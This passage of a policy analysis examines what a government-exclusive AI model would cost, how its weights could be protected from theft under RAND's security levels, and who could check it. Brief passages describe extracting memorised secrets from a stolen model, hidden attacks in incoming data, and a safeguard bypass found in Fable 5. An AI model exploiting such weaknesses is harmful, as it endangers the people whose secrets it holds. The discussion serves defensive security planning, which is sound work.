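OpenAI's spending is the best documented, though most of the figures are outsiders' estimates. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, warns elsewhere that its figures for OpenAI's research spending rest on press projections and are "quite uncertain".

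OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a budget of about $17 billion that year. OpenAI split the 2025 money roughly evenly between research and serving its users.

| Cost | Best recent figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $500 million (OpenAI, 2024) | Estimate |
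| Experiments and other research computing | $4.5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | What remains of the estimated total |
| Machines and power | $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips, plus 130 to 180 megawatts | Estimate by Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Running models for users | About $8 billion (OpenAI, 2025) | Half of the 2025 budget implied above |

Adding up the rows would count some costs twice. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so the hourly price it pays already includes the machines and their electricity. A national laboratory would be more likely to buy its chips. If it paid $4 billion for a cluster and used it for four years, the hardware would cost $1 billion a year. Berg and Ho (2025) assume in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that hardware is about 80 per cent of the cost of owning such a system, which would bring the total to about $1.25 billion a year. None of these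 figures includes researchers' pay.

Running the model would cost a government much less than it costs OpenAI. OpenAI has around a billion users, so the $8 billion it spends on running its models comes to about $8 per user a year. At that rate, the Pentagon could serve GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users for about $14 million a year, or $140 million if they used the model ten times as heavily.

Having few users is a disadvantage for everything else, though, because training costs the same however many people use the model. A $1 billion training run costs about $1 per OpenAI user and nearly $600 per GenAI.mil user.

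### The price of one training run

Denain and Wu convert the size of a training run into dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For most models they assume Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Developers typically achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that speed in base training, and renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table uses 25 per cent and $2 an hour.

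| Training run | Operations | Cost of rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to 10 billion tokens of documents | 4.2 × 10²¹ | $9,000 |
| AuroraGPT-7B, from scratch | 8.4 × 10²² | $190,000 |
| A model like Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| A model like Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.1 billion |

The operation counts for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 are rough estimates. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than base training, so a model trained heavily with it would cost more than the table indicates.

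Even with those caveats, the gap between the last two rows is striking, because Kimi K2.5 was the slightly better model. A government content to follow the leaders might pay millions for a final training run instead of a billion.

Followers should also need fewer experiments, because they can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours about what works and study finished models. If so, they would spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. The evidence is mixed. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget. Among two Chinese followers, the share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax but only 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

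MiniMax may also have saved money by distilling Claude, which would defeat a government's purpose in building its own model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

The Chinese budgets were modest by government standards. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Z.ai's figure covers only services it bought from other companies, not its own hardware, and both companies have probably spent more since. Still, a rich government could probably afford a respectable second-rank model at this scale of spending, if it could find the people to build it.

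### Paying again every year

Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year draws on *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, whose central figure was 2.4. Suppose a government pays $1 billion for its first run, trains a new model every year and matches that growth. Five models would cost, in billions of dollars:

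1 + 2.4 + 5.8 + 13.8 + 33.2 ≈ 56

The fifth run accounts for more than half the total. The total also depends heavily on how fast costs grow. Five runs would cost $31 billion if costs doubled each year and $210 billion if they grew 3.5-fold each year. These totals leave out experiments. If final runs took a fifth of the research computing budget, a larger share than at OpenAI, the $56 billion would become about $280 billion.

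Training costs won't necessarily keep growing 2.4 times a year. OpenAI's whole computing budget is growing faster than that in 2026, but about half of the 2025 budget went on serving users. Training runs also grow unevenly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to train each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much computing as the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. A $33 billion run in the fifth year would cost two-thirds of what OpenAI has committed to spend on all its computing in 2026, so growth may well slow before then.

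A government could instead spend $1 billion every year and accept a growing lag. Its models would keep improving, because better chips and methods make it cheaper to match a model that already exists. If the frontier's cost grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the cost of matching an existing model falls by a factor of *h*, the lag grows each year by:

ln *g* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *h*) years

With *g* = 2.4 and an assumed *h* of 3, the lag grows by about five months a year, so a government that started level with the leaders would be 21 months behind after four years. The lag would grow by a full year every year if matching an old model never got cheaper, and by only about three months a year if it got ten times cheaper each year. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 suggests that *h* can be very high, at least for a company free to learn from its rivals however it likes. A government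 laboratory would probably begin at least a year behind, and the lag would grow from there.

### What Washington has offered

US spending on the Genesis Mission is far below these sums, and most of it is not for large language models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million in funding for a shared computing and data platform, a consortium that builds scientific models, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 smaller awards for data and specialised models.

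The department spends more on AI than that, but across a wide range of work. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's total AI budget at $889 million for fiscal year 2026, including the cost of buying commercial AI tools. NNSA, the part of the department with the best reason to want a secret model, has $283 million of this. For 2027, the White House requested $225 million for NNSA's AI work, a cut of about a fifth, while asking to more than double the department's total AI budget.

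The Department of Energy's FY 2027 request included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the Genesis Mission. That was more than the proposed increase in the department's AI funding, so AI funding for the rest of the department would have fallen by about $120 million. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* contains a single budget line for the office, mainly for AI supercomputers and the buildings and equipment around them. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) names three machines, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. A government could train a model on computers like these, but the request sets aside no money to do it.

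The $1.2 billion would also have been one-time money, which could buy a computer but not pay for a new model every year. The White House wanted to take it from unspent 2021 infrastructure law funds, which Zhang traces to a programme for hydrogen hubs.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). It preferred to fund the department's existing Office of Science, which would get $8.53 billion, $275 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The appropriators still supported the Genesis Mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU, a society of Earth and space scientists (2026).

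In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would cap funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million, FedScoop reported. That is less than 1 per cent of the $54.2 billion reported for the whole department in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA, EM*.

The White House made its request on 3 April, but Congress had not passed a final bill by late November, nearly eight months later. A stopgap law kept the department at its 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and the new office had no budget of its own in 2026. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost of a frontier training run would have risen by about three-quarters between the request and late November.

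### Why the big totals don't compare

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. These figures are much larger than the awards, but they are not a fund the department could spend on a training run. Much of the Genesis money isn't new either. IFP, an American think tank, reported that most of the funding for teams working on the mission's research challenges came from ordinary department budgets. The 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA.

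Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about 600 times what the White House requested for its new office, but the ratio means little because the budgets cover different things. The companies' money pays for land, buildings and chips that last for years and also serve cloud customers and advertisers, while government budgets include salaries and research grants. Some of the $725 billion may also pay for data centres that companies use to supply the Genesis Mission, so adding company and government spending could count the same machines twice.

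A better comparison is the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025. But the department would share its $1.2 billion of machines among many scientists, while OpenAI could use all its research computing to improve its own models.

### How large could a national project be?

A government willing to spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project could outspend any company. At its peak, that project used 0.4 per cent of US economic output, a share that Berg and Ho put at about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme reached 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion, which is several times the Department of Energy's entire budget.

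Berg and Ho calculated that three years of Apollo-scale spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. They got a second estimate of 3 × 10²⁹ by projecting Nvidia's sales in the United States and assuming one project took most of the chips. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

In the second calculation, the project would need the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers together used about 6 million at the end of 2025. The project would draw 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City's average demand and about 32 times what the department's existing computers draw.

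Berg and Ho think the government could get the electricity by giving the project priority over other users and drawing on gas plants already planned for 2027. Building the data centres may take longer than they allow. Epoch AI says sites of more than a gigawatt usually take years to build, and gives about two years for one in Abilene, Texas, and four or five for Meta's Hyperion. Berg and Ho concede that engineers need time for trial runs, that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that such a large order would raise prices.

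These estimates, published in July 2025, were not a prediction that the project would happen. There is no public sign that it has begun, so the 2027 date now looks very unlikely. The main assumption, that the government would gather private companies' computing into one project, would also be politically hard to carry out. Companies could no longer use the chips the project took for their own research or customers, and the $244 billion doesn't include that loss.

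The same method gives a rough estimate of what the sums before Congress could buy. If the department spent $1.2 billion a year for three years on this alone, it could afford a 100-day run of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly larger than Grok 4's. The Senate's ceiling would pay for a run of about 2.3 × 10²⁶. Either would be a serious training run by mid-2025 standards, but would leave no money for the department's other intended uses of the funds.

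### Cheaper routes

A government can avoid most of the cost by adapting a base model that someone else has trained. The chips needed to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to a large collection of documents cost less than a used car. The main expenses are staff, secure buildings and data preparation. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that the department still has "a huge amount of effort" ahead to make its datasets ready for AI, although teams have already prepared hundreds of them.

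Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that adapting an open model to a national language would cost in the single-digit millions. If a government spent $5 million on each adaptation and repeated the work every year, five generations would cost $25 million, compared with $56 billion for the training runs above. An open-weight parent model is free, while a licensed one adds a fee that the company can raise. Either way, the company that trains the parent pays the rising cost of frontier training. The government saves this money but gives up isolation, because its model would keep most of the parent's weaknesses.

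Small specialised models are also cheap, and they can be properly separate. A laboratory could train a model the size of AuroraGPT-7B every month for about $2 million a year in chips. It could train a model only on simulations as often for about the same amount, plus the cost of the simulations.

If the government wants a general-purpose model with its own base, a reserved model may be the best value. The company has already paid for the experiments behind its public model, so the government would mainly be buying another final run. At OpenAI, final runs accounted for only about a tenth of research computing. The company would want a profit, and would charge for chips it could otherwise use to train its next product or serve customers. But a government laboratory would also have to pay for chips, and would have to repeat many of the experiments.

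### The price of free computing

Industry's $2.5 billion is more than five times the Senate's proposed ceiling for Genesis work. It saves scientists who need a good model now money, and it lets the department spend its own money on data and instruments. It also makes the laboratories more dependent on the companies that a government model is supposed to replace.

How much researchers come to depend on a company will vary with the kind of help it gives them. Computing credits could in principle pay for training a separate model, if the company allowed it. Model access and free tokens can be used only for the company's own product, and researchers who build their software and working habits around that product will find it harder to leave. They may not be able to train a replacement on its answers, because AI companies' standard terms usually forbid customers from building competing models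 that way.

Companies can also decline to renew their support or fall out with the government. Anthropic, which pledged help to the Genesis Mission, spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon. If all the companies withdrew, replacing their support at its stated value of $2.5 billion would take more than five years of Genesis funding at the Senate's level.

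## Could a government keep its own model from being stolen?

A government could probably make its own model harder to steal than a commercial one by keeping it off the internet and giving fewer people access. This would stop most attackers, but it would not reliably stop the few foreign intelligence services that would want the model most. Insiders would also remain a risk, since US agencies have repeatedly lost secrets to their own cleared staff.

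### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of protecting weights use a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to seizing the building. They estimated which attackers could use each method, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker a system at that level should withstand.

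| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight control of who can reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
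| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. The leading state hackers can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority ones. For those, they can design tools for a single target and spend years on the attack.

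The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely access the weights, with some insisting on no more than the low tens. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

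The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since turned the top level, SL5, into a draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They therefore prioritize requirements with long lead times, such as shielded buildings and redesigned chips.

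The design is an air-gapped network containing smaller "weight enclaves". Only machines in an enclave can read the weights, and those machines run only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers mostly work outside the enclave and send requests to it.

Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, in case an attacker defeats everything else. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in all, and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second:

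time to copy the weights = 2 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6 years

A thief could shrink the weights to a quarter of that size, with some loss of quality, but copying them would still take about 19 months. The copying would also use up the whole allowance, so staff would notice that the model had stopped answering.

At about four bytes per token, the same limit allows 2,500 tokens a second. A comfortable reading speed is about six tokens a second, so roughly 400 people could receive answers at once. That would be plenty for a small weapons team but not for GenAI.mil, which has 1.7 million users. If one user in a hundred were receiving an answer at any moment, the limit would have to be about 400 kilobytes a second. A thief could then copy the weights in about two months, or in two weeks after shrinking them to a quarter of their size. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits.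 Some called them incredibly useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Differences in how many users a system serves may explain part of that disagreement.

### What a classified facility adds

A top secret facility meets only some of the requirements for SL5. Protection equivalent to the US rules for top secret intelligence is one of the 17 measures RAND adds at that level. Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the construction rules for rooms where US agencies handle such intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that stop one person from following another in. But they think SL5 may need an updated version of those rules, because a data centre is very different from a secure office.

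A company can build a shielded room too, but it will find it harder to copy the government's checks on people. US law bars most private employers from giving staff polygraph tests, for example, while intelligence agencies use them routinely. Agencies can also learn from intercepted messages or a defector that a foreign service has recruited someone on the staff. Gekker and colleagues want the government to share such intelligence with AI companies, which would give the companies some of this advantage. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they leave open whether it would be enough.

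The government's biggest advantage may be that it doesn't have to sell access to its model. RAND points out that commercial models must be constantly available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A government can put its model on a closed network, accept slow and inconvenient access, and leave a fault unrepaired until a cleared engineer arrives. RAND's SL5 requires accepting such tradeoffs, since it puts security well ahead of availability.

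The advantage is greatest for a finished model that staff only run. Weights are most exposed during training, which requires more people, more software and more changes to the code, and a government that trained its own model would have to protect them throughout that stage. A company would train a model reserved for the government, and moving the finished weights to a secure facility would not help if someone had already stolen them from the company.

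### What it leaves open

Attackers have crossed air gaps. In 2008 an infected flash drive put spyware onto classified US military networks, and the Stuxnet virus reached Iranian uranium centrifuges on an isolated network. Neither attack involved stealing anything as large as a set of weights. It is easier to get a small program onto an isolated network than to copy terabytes off it, so isolation protects the weights from theft better than it protects the model from sabotage.

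A useful model also needs a steady supply of outside material, such as software updates and new documents for analysis. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until an automated detector and a person have checked it for hidden attacks. They admit that today's detectors are not good enough to catch a sophisticated adversary. Having a person check everything would also defeat the purpose of using a model to read thousands of intercepted messages, so an intelligence agency would probably have to relax that rule.

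The chips are another weakness, because a government would buy them from the same companies as everyone else. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can keep data in their memory private, but this protection depends partly on the host computer's main processor. Commercial chipmakers also do not design these protections to withstand a physical attack, so a spy with access to the machine room might get past them. A large government order could persuade a manufacturer to improve the next design, but that would take years.

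Moving weights between sites creates more opportunities for theft. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each enclave in a single building and sending any large transfer on encrypted drives. The federated training that produced Chandler would then need couriers for every exchange of weights. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where he writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a capable state's most determined efforts. He wants the government to start with small pilot sites that run models but don't do base training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and operated with companies, like the national laboratories. He expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of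 dollars, at least eight times what the White House requested for the Department of Energy's new AI office.

### The US government's record

American agencies have lost secrets to both insiders and outside attackers. In the best-known cases, insiders took classified material, while outsiders got into the nuclear weapons agency's unclassified networks.

| Case | Who did it | Did they reach classified material? |
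|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1940s | Insiders spying for the Soviet Union | Yes |
| NSA documents, 2013 | An insider, Edward Snowden | Yes |
| NSA hacking tools, published from 2016 | Never publicly established | Yes |
| CIA hacking tools, published in 2017 | An insider, Joshua Schulte | Yes |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Outsiders, whom the US identified as Russian intelligence | Not at NNSA, according to the Department of Energy |
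| Pentagon briefing slides, 2023 | An insider, Jack Teixeira | Yes |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Outsiders | Not at NNSA, as far as is known |

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both worked at Los Alamos, and each gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its copy. Their spying is closer to the theft of training methods than of weights, because a physicist could remember the main ideas of the bomb but nobody can memorise a trillion weights. In a later report, RAND extended its security levels to training methods, which it considers far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

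Snowden's case is more relevant to the theft of a large file. He was a contractor with a top secret clearance who copied documents from the National Security Agency's classified systems onto portable storage. A House committee later put the number at about 1.5 million. According to prosecutors, Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took home up to 50 terabytes of material over two decades before his arrest in 2016. Fifty terabytes is 25 times the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example.

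Whoever obtains a stolen model can use it against its makers and their allies, as with a stolen hacking tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools in August 2016, and the WannaCry attack of May 2017 used one of them to disable computers in British hospitals. The United States blamed North Korea for that attack.

The CIA's loss may be the most worrying precedent. Schulte, a software developer, took the agency's tools in the spring of 2016, and the CIA learned of it when WikiLeaks began publishing them the following March. An internal review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, put the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers thought the CIA might never have noticed if a foreign state had taken the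 material and kept quiet, and the theft of a model could go unnoticed in the same way.

In April 2023, classified briefing slides about the war in Ukraine appeared online. Fortune (2023) reported that the defence secretary ordered a review of who received such material. Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Air National Guard, had been sharing secrets with an online chat group. He, Snowden, Martin and Schulte all held top secret clearances. Their cases are a strong argument for limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people, as some of RAND's experts wanted, and for requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handles them.

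The record of outside attacks on NNSA is more reassuring, at least about classified networks. In the SolarWinds operation, attackers hid malicious code in a routine update to network management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed the update. The Department of Energy said the intruders reached only business networks. The operation still shows that a signed update from a trusted supplier can carry an attack, and staff could carry such an update by hand into a sealed network that holds model weights.

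The 2025 attack exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for managing documents. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed source who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. A department spokesman, quoted by Cyber Daily, confirmed the attack began affecting the department, including NNSA, on 18 July. Microsoft said three Chinese groups were exploiting the flaw and that it was still investigating others, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2*. The attack would have put model weights at risk if they were stored on an ordinary office network, but probably not if they were on a classified one.

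This public record probably understates how often outsiders succeed. A leak becomes known when someone publishes the documents, but spies try to keep a successful intrusion hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Auditors have also found weaknesses in everyday security. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General issued 33 cybersecurity findings in fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. A separate review of 29 sites found that the sites had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from 2024, according to Exchange Monitor. The other 44 covered basic matters such as who can log in to what and how staff configure and monitor machines.

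The watchdog also warned in December 2025 that the department had no overall framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported. Most of these findings concern unclassified systems, so they do not show that classified systems are insecure. But access control and careful configuration belong to RAND's lowest security levels, and an organisation that repeatedly gets them wrong on unclassified systems may also do so on classified ones.

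### How well do companies protect their weights?

Companies have also had insider problems. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. He had copied the files to a personal account over about a year. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that OpenAI has reported breaches by intruders looking for details of its model designs. In one breach in early 2023, a hacker read staff discussions on an internal forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

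There is less evidence about the weights themselves. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, although companies were moving them into data centres. Stealing from a laptop is far easier than stealing from a guarded server room. The speaker's account fits the anonymous claim in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

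Nevo is also unimpressed by what the companies had promised by 2025. For a model that would make mass-casualty attacks substantially easier, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, which does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for a comparable danger. A company may do better than its public commitments, but outsiders could hold it only to those. Nevo thinks the market won't fix this, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that slows down for security may lose ground to its rivals.

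Some companies have tightened their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights and requiring two people to approve some kinds of access. RAND recommends both measures at its higher security levels. Anthropic did not claim that its new protections would stop the most sophisticated attackers. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 draft. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among their ten most important projects, but it still had to be designed and built.

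Companies can also pay security engineers more than the government can, repair faults faster and use the newest AI models to search their own code for weaknesses. In the SharePoint attack, the government's ordinary networks were safer where a company ran the software. The Department of Energy said it had suffered little because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, and the flaw affected only servers that organisations ran for themselves.

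Government ownership matters much less to a model's security than how its weights are stored and who can reach them. A closed network with a few dozen cleared users would probably protect weights better than any company does today. But a government model that served a million people on an ordinary office network might be easier to steal than a commercial one.

### Secrets inside the weights

The Pentagon has discussed training models on classified documents. A spy would value such a model for the classified information it contained as well as for its abilities. A thief could question it, without filters or a limit on attempts, to extract passages it had memorised, particularly those that appeared many times in its training text.

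Replacing a stolen model would not undo the damage. The stolen model would become less useful as a tool once better ones appeared, but if it revealed the name of an agent in a foreign government, that agent would be in danger for as long as they lived there.

Secrets can also leak without a theft. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and staff see only what they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that training one model on everything would destroy this arrangement. An analyst who works on Iraq could ask it for the real names of American agents in Asia. The model cannot reliably restrict each fact to the people cleared to know it, because training spreads all the information across the same weights.

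Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at CSIS, calls this a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." A model fed too little can't do its job.

Raymond favours keeping secrets out of the weights by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which each group of users has its own library of documents. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches the library she is cleared for, gives the relevant passages to an ordinary model, and can delete both question and answer when the session ends. The model is never trained on the secrets, so a thief who took the weights would not get them. Raymond's company sells software for preparing such libraries, but the argument is sound without relying on his authority.

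Retrieval works best when the answer is in a few documents that the search can find, and less well when an analyst needs a pattern that runs through thousands of reports. The libraries also need guarding, but an agency can restrict access to each one separately, which it can't do with facts stored in the same set of weights.

For work that does require training on secrets, an agency could compromise by keeping a base model free of secrets and training a small add-on for each compartment, using the low-rank method described earlier for dividing ownership. The system would load only the add-ons that a user was cleared for. Someone who stole one add-on would learn only that compartment's secrets. However, the agency would have to retrain every add-on whenever it replaced the base model.

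### Could a theft look like preparation for war?

Putting a valuable model in a nuclear weapons laboratory creates a danger that an AI company's data centre doesn't. CSIS notes that AI companies and laboratories increasingly share data stores and computing tools outside the classified networks. A foreign intelligence service might break into one of these systems to steal commercial AI and get close to nuclear work in the process.

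American officials who found an intruder near nuclear systems would have to guess the motive, and they might conclude that the intruder was studying the US deterrent before an attack. CSIS fears that a theft that would normally bring a mild response, or none, could then lead to retaliation with fewer of the usual checks. The prospect of such retaliation might also deter some spies.

The US response to past attacks on NNSA suggests that officials can keep calm. After SolarWinds, the United States waited until April 2021, then sanctioned Russia and expelled ten diplomats. The SharePoint breach led to no known military response either. But both attacks stayed on unclassified networks, and neither happened during a crisis. A breach of Venado, which runs an OpenAI model on the same classified network as weapons research, would be much harder to dismiss as commercial spying, especially during a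 confrontation over Taiwan.

A government could avoid most of this risk by keeping a general-purpose model away from the weapons laboratories, since an office assistant for civil servants doesn't need to share a building or a network with nuclear simulations. The risk would remain for a model built for weapons designers, which does need to run alongside those simulations and is the kind NNSA has the best reason to want.

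CSIS also expects spies to turn to softer targets as the laboratories improve their defences. An attacker may be able to steal valuable material from any university, contractor or cloud company that shares the laboratories' data, without breaching NNSA itself. For a government model, the softest target might be the contractor that prepared its training data or the company that trained its base model.

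### One target or several?

A government model that trailed the commercial ones would be a poor target for a thief who wanted powerful AI. Criminals would have little use for it, and a rival state could get something better from a company or, in many cases, by downloading an open-weight model. Those who still wanted to steal it would mostly be foreign intelligence services seeking the secrets in its weights or a way to deceive the officials who used it. The model would therefore face fewer but much stronger attackers than a commercial one.

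Attackers might give a government-built model higher priority than a hosted copy of a commercial model. The hosted copy is one target among many, and SL4 might be enough to protect it. A publicly announced national model with its own budget would be an obvious candidate for one of the few top-priority operations that only SL5 could resist.

Merging the leading companies into one project could reduce the chance that a rival steals a frontier model. Suppose each of five companies has a 20 per cent chance of losing its model in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Even if a single project attracted more attention and its chance of theft doubled to 40 per cent, a rival would be less likely to get a frontier model. The government could also build one extremely secure site instead of five.

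Merging the five companies' work into one government project would leave thieves fewer targets, but a successful spy would get the best model and the combined methods of all five. The project would also bring thousands of researchers into one organisation, and a few spies were enough to leak atomic secrets from Los Alamos. A separate government model that left the companies as they were would instead give thieves a sixth target.

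Spreading work across several suppliers doesn't by itself reduce the government's average loss. If each model has a one in five chance of being stolen in a given year, a government using five suppliers should expect about one theft a year, exposing a fifth of its work, while a government using one model should expect a theft about every five years, exposing all of it. Several smaller losses are easier to survive, since most offices could keep working while the affected ones switched models.

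A single model is the better choice only if the government can guard it much more closely than companies guard theirs. That is plausible for a small model on a closed network with few users, and much less so for one that every department depends on.

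## Who can check a model that only the government may use?

Almost everyone able to check a government-exclusive model would work for the government or need a security clearance from it. Cleared testers, inspectors general and congressional committees can examine secret systems, but there are few of them, and the executive branch controls much of what they see. A commercial model gets far more scrutiny, because anyone with a subscription can test it.

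### What public release adds besides revenue

Users find faults in a model by using it. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10 million, a weapons laboratory with 3,000 users who each have 20 conversations a day would encounter it about once every 170 days. At one conversation a day each, GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would encounter it about every six days, and a billion users of a public model would encounter it 100 times a day. Someone still has to recognise the fault and report it, which is more likely when the fault appears often.

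Other people look for faults on purpose. Amazon, which sells its own models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and this discovery led to the June shutdown. Independent evaluators also think of tests that a developer's own staff would not, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The US government has tried replacing this kind of scrutiny with review by a small cleared group. In 1993 it asked five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher for scrambling phone calls, and they found no significant weakness. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a device that used Skipjack and found a way to defeat the device's wiretap feature without breaking the cipher. Nobody has publicly broken the full cipher since NSA published it in 1998. The reviewers were right about the cipher, but the flaw was in a part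 of the system that their report didn't cover.

Secrecy has a benefit, though, because an adversary who can't query a model can't practise attacking it. Cryptographers prefer designs that stay secure even when everyone knows how they work. Nobody can yet build a language model like that, so keeping adversaries away matters more for a language model than for a cipher.

Openness matters more than secrecy when the main danger is accidental errors rather than attacks. A model that helps a million officials decide on pensions or visas will make mistakes that harm members of the public. With that many users, an adversary could probably find someone to query it even if it were secret. Secrecy matters more for a model that a few hundred specialists use on a closed network, especially if they check its answers against experiments.

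A hosted copy gets both benefits to some extent, since the public tests the same weights and the closed network keeps strangers away from the government's machines. A separate model loses most of the free testing. The error studies roughly suggest that about half of a commercial model's faults would also occur in the government's. If so, cleared testers could check the government's model for published faults and expect to find about half of them, but they would have to discover the faults unique to that model without outside help.

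### Cleared testers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious body to test a secret model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

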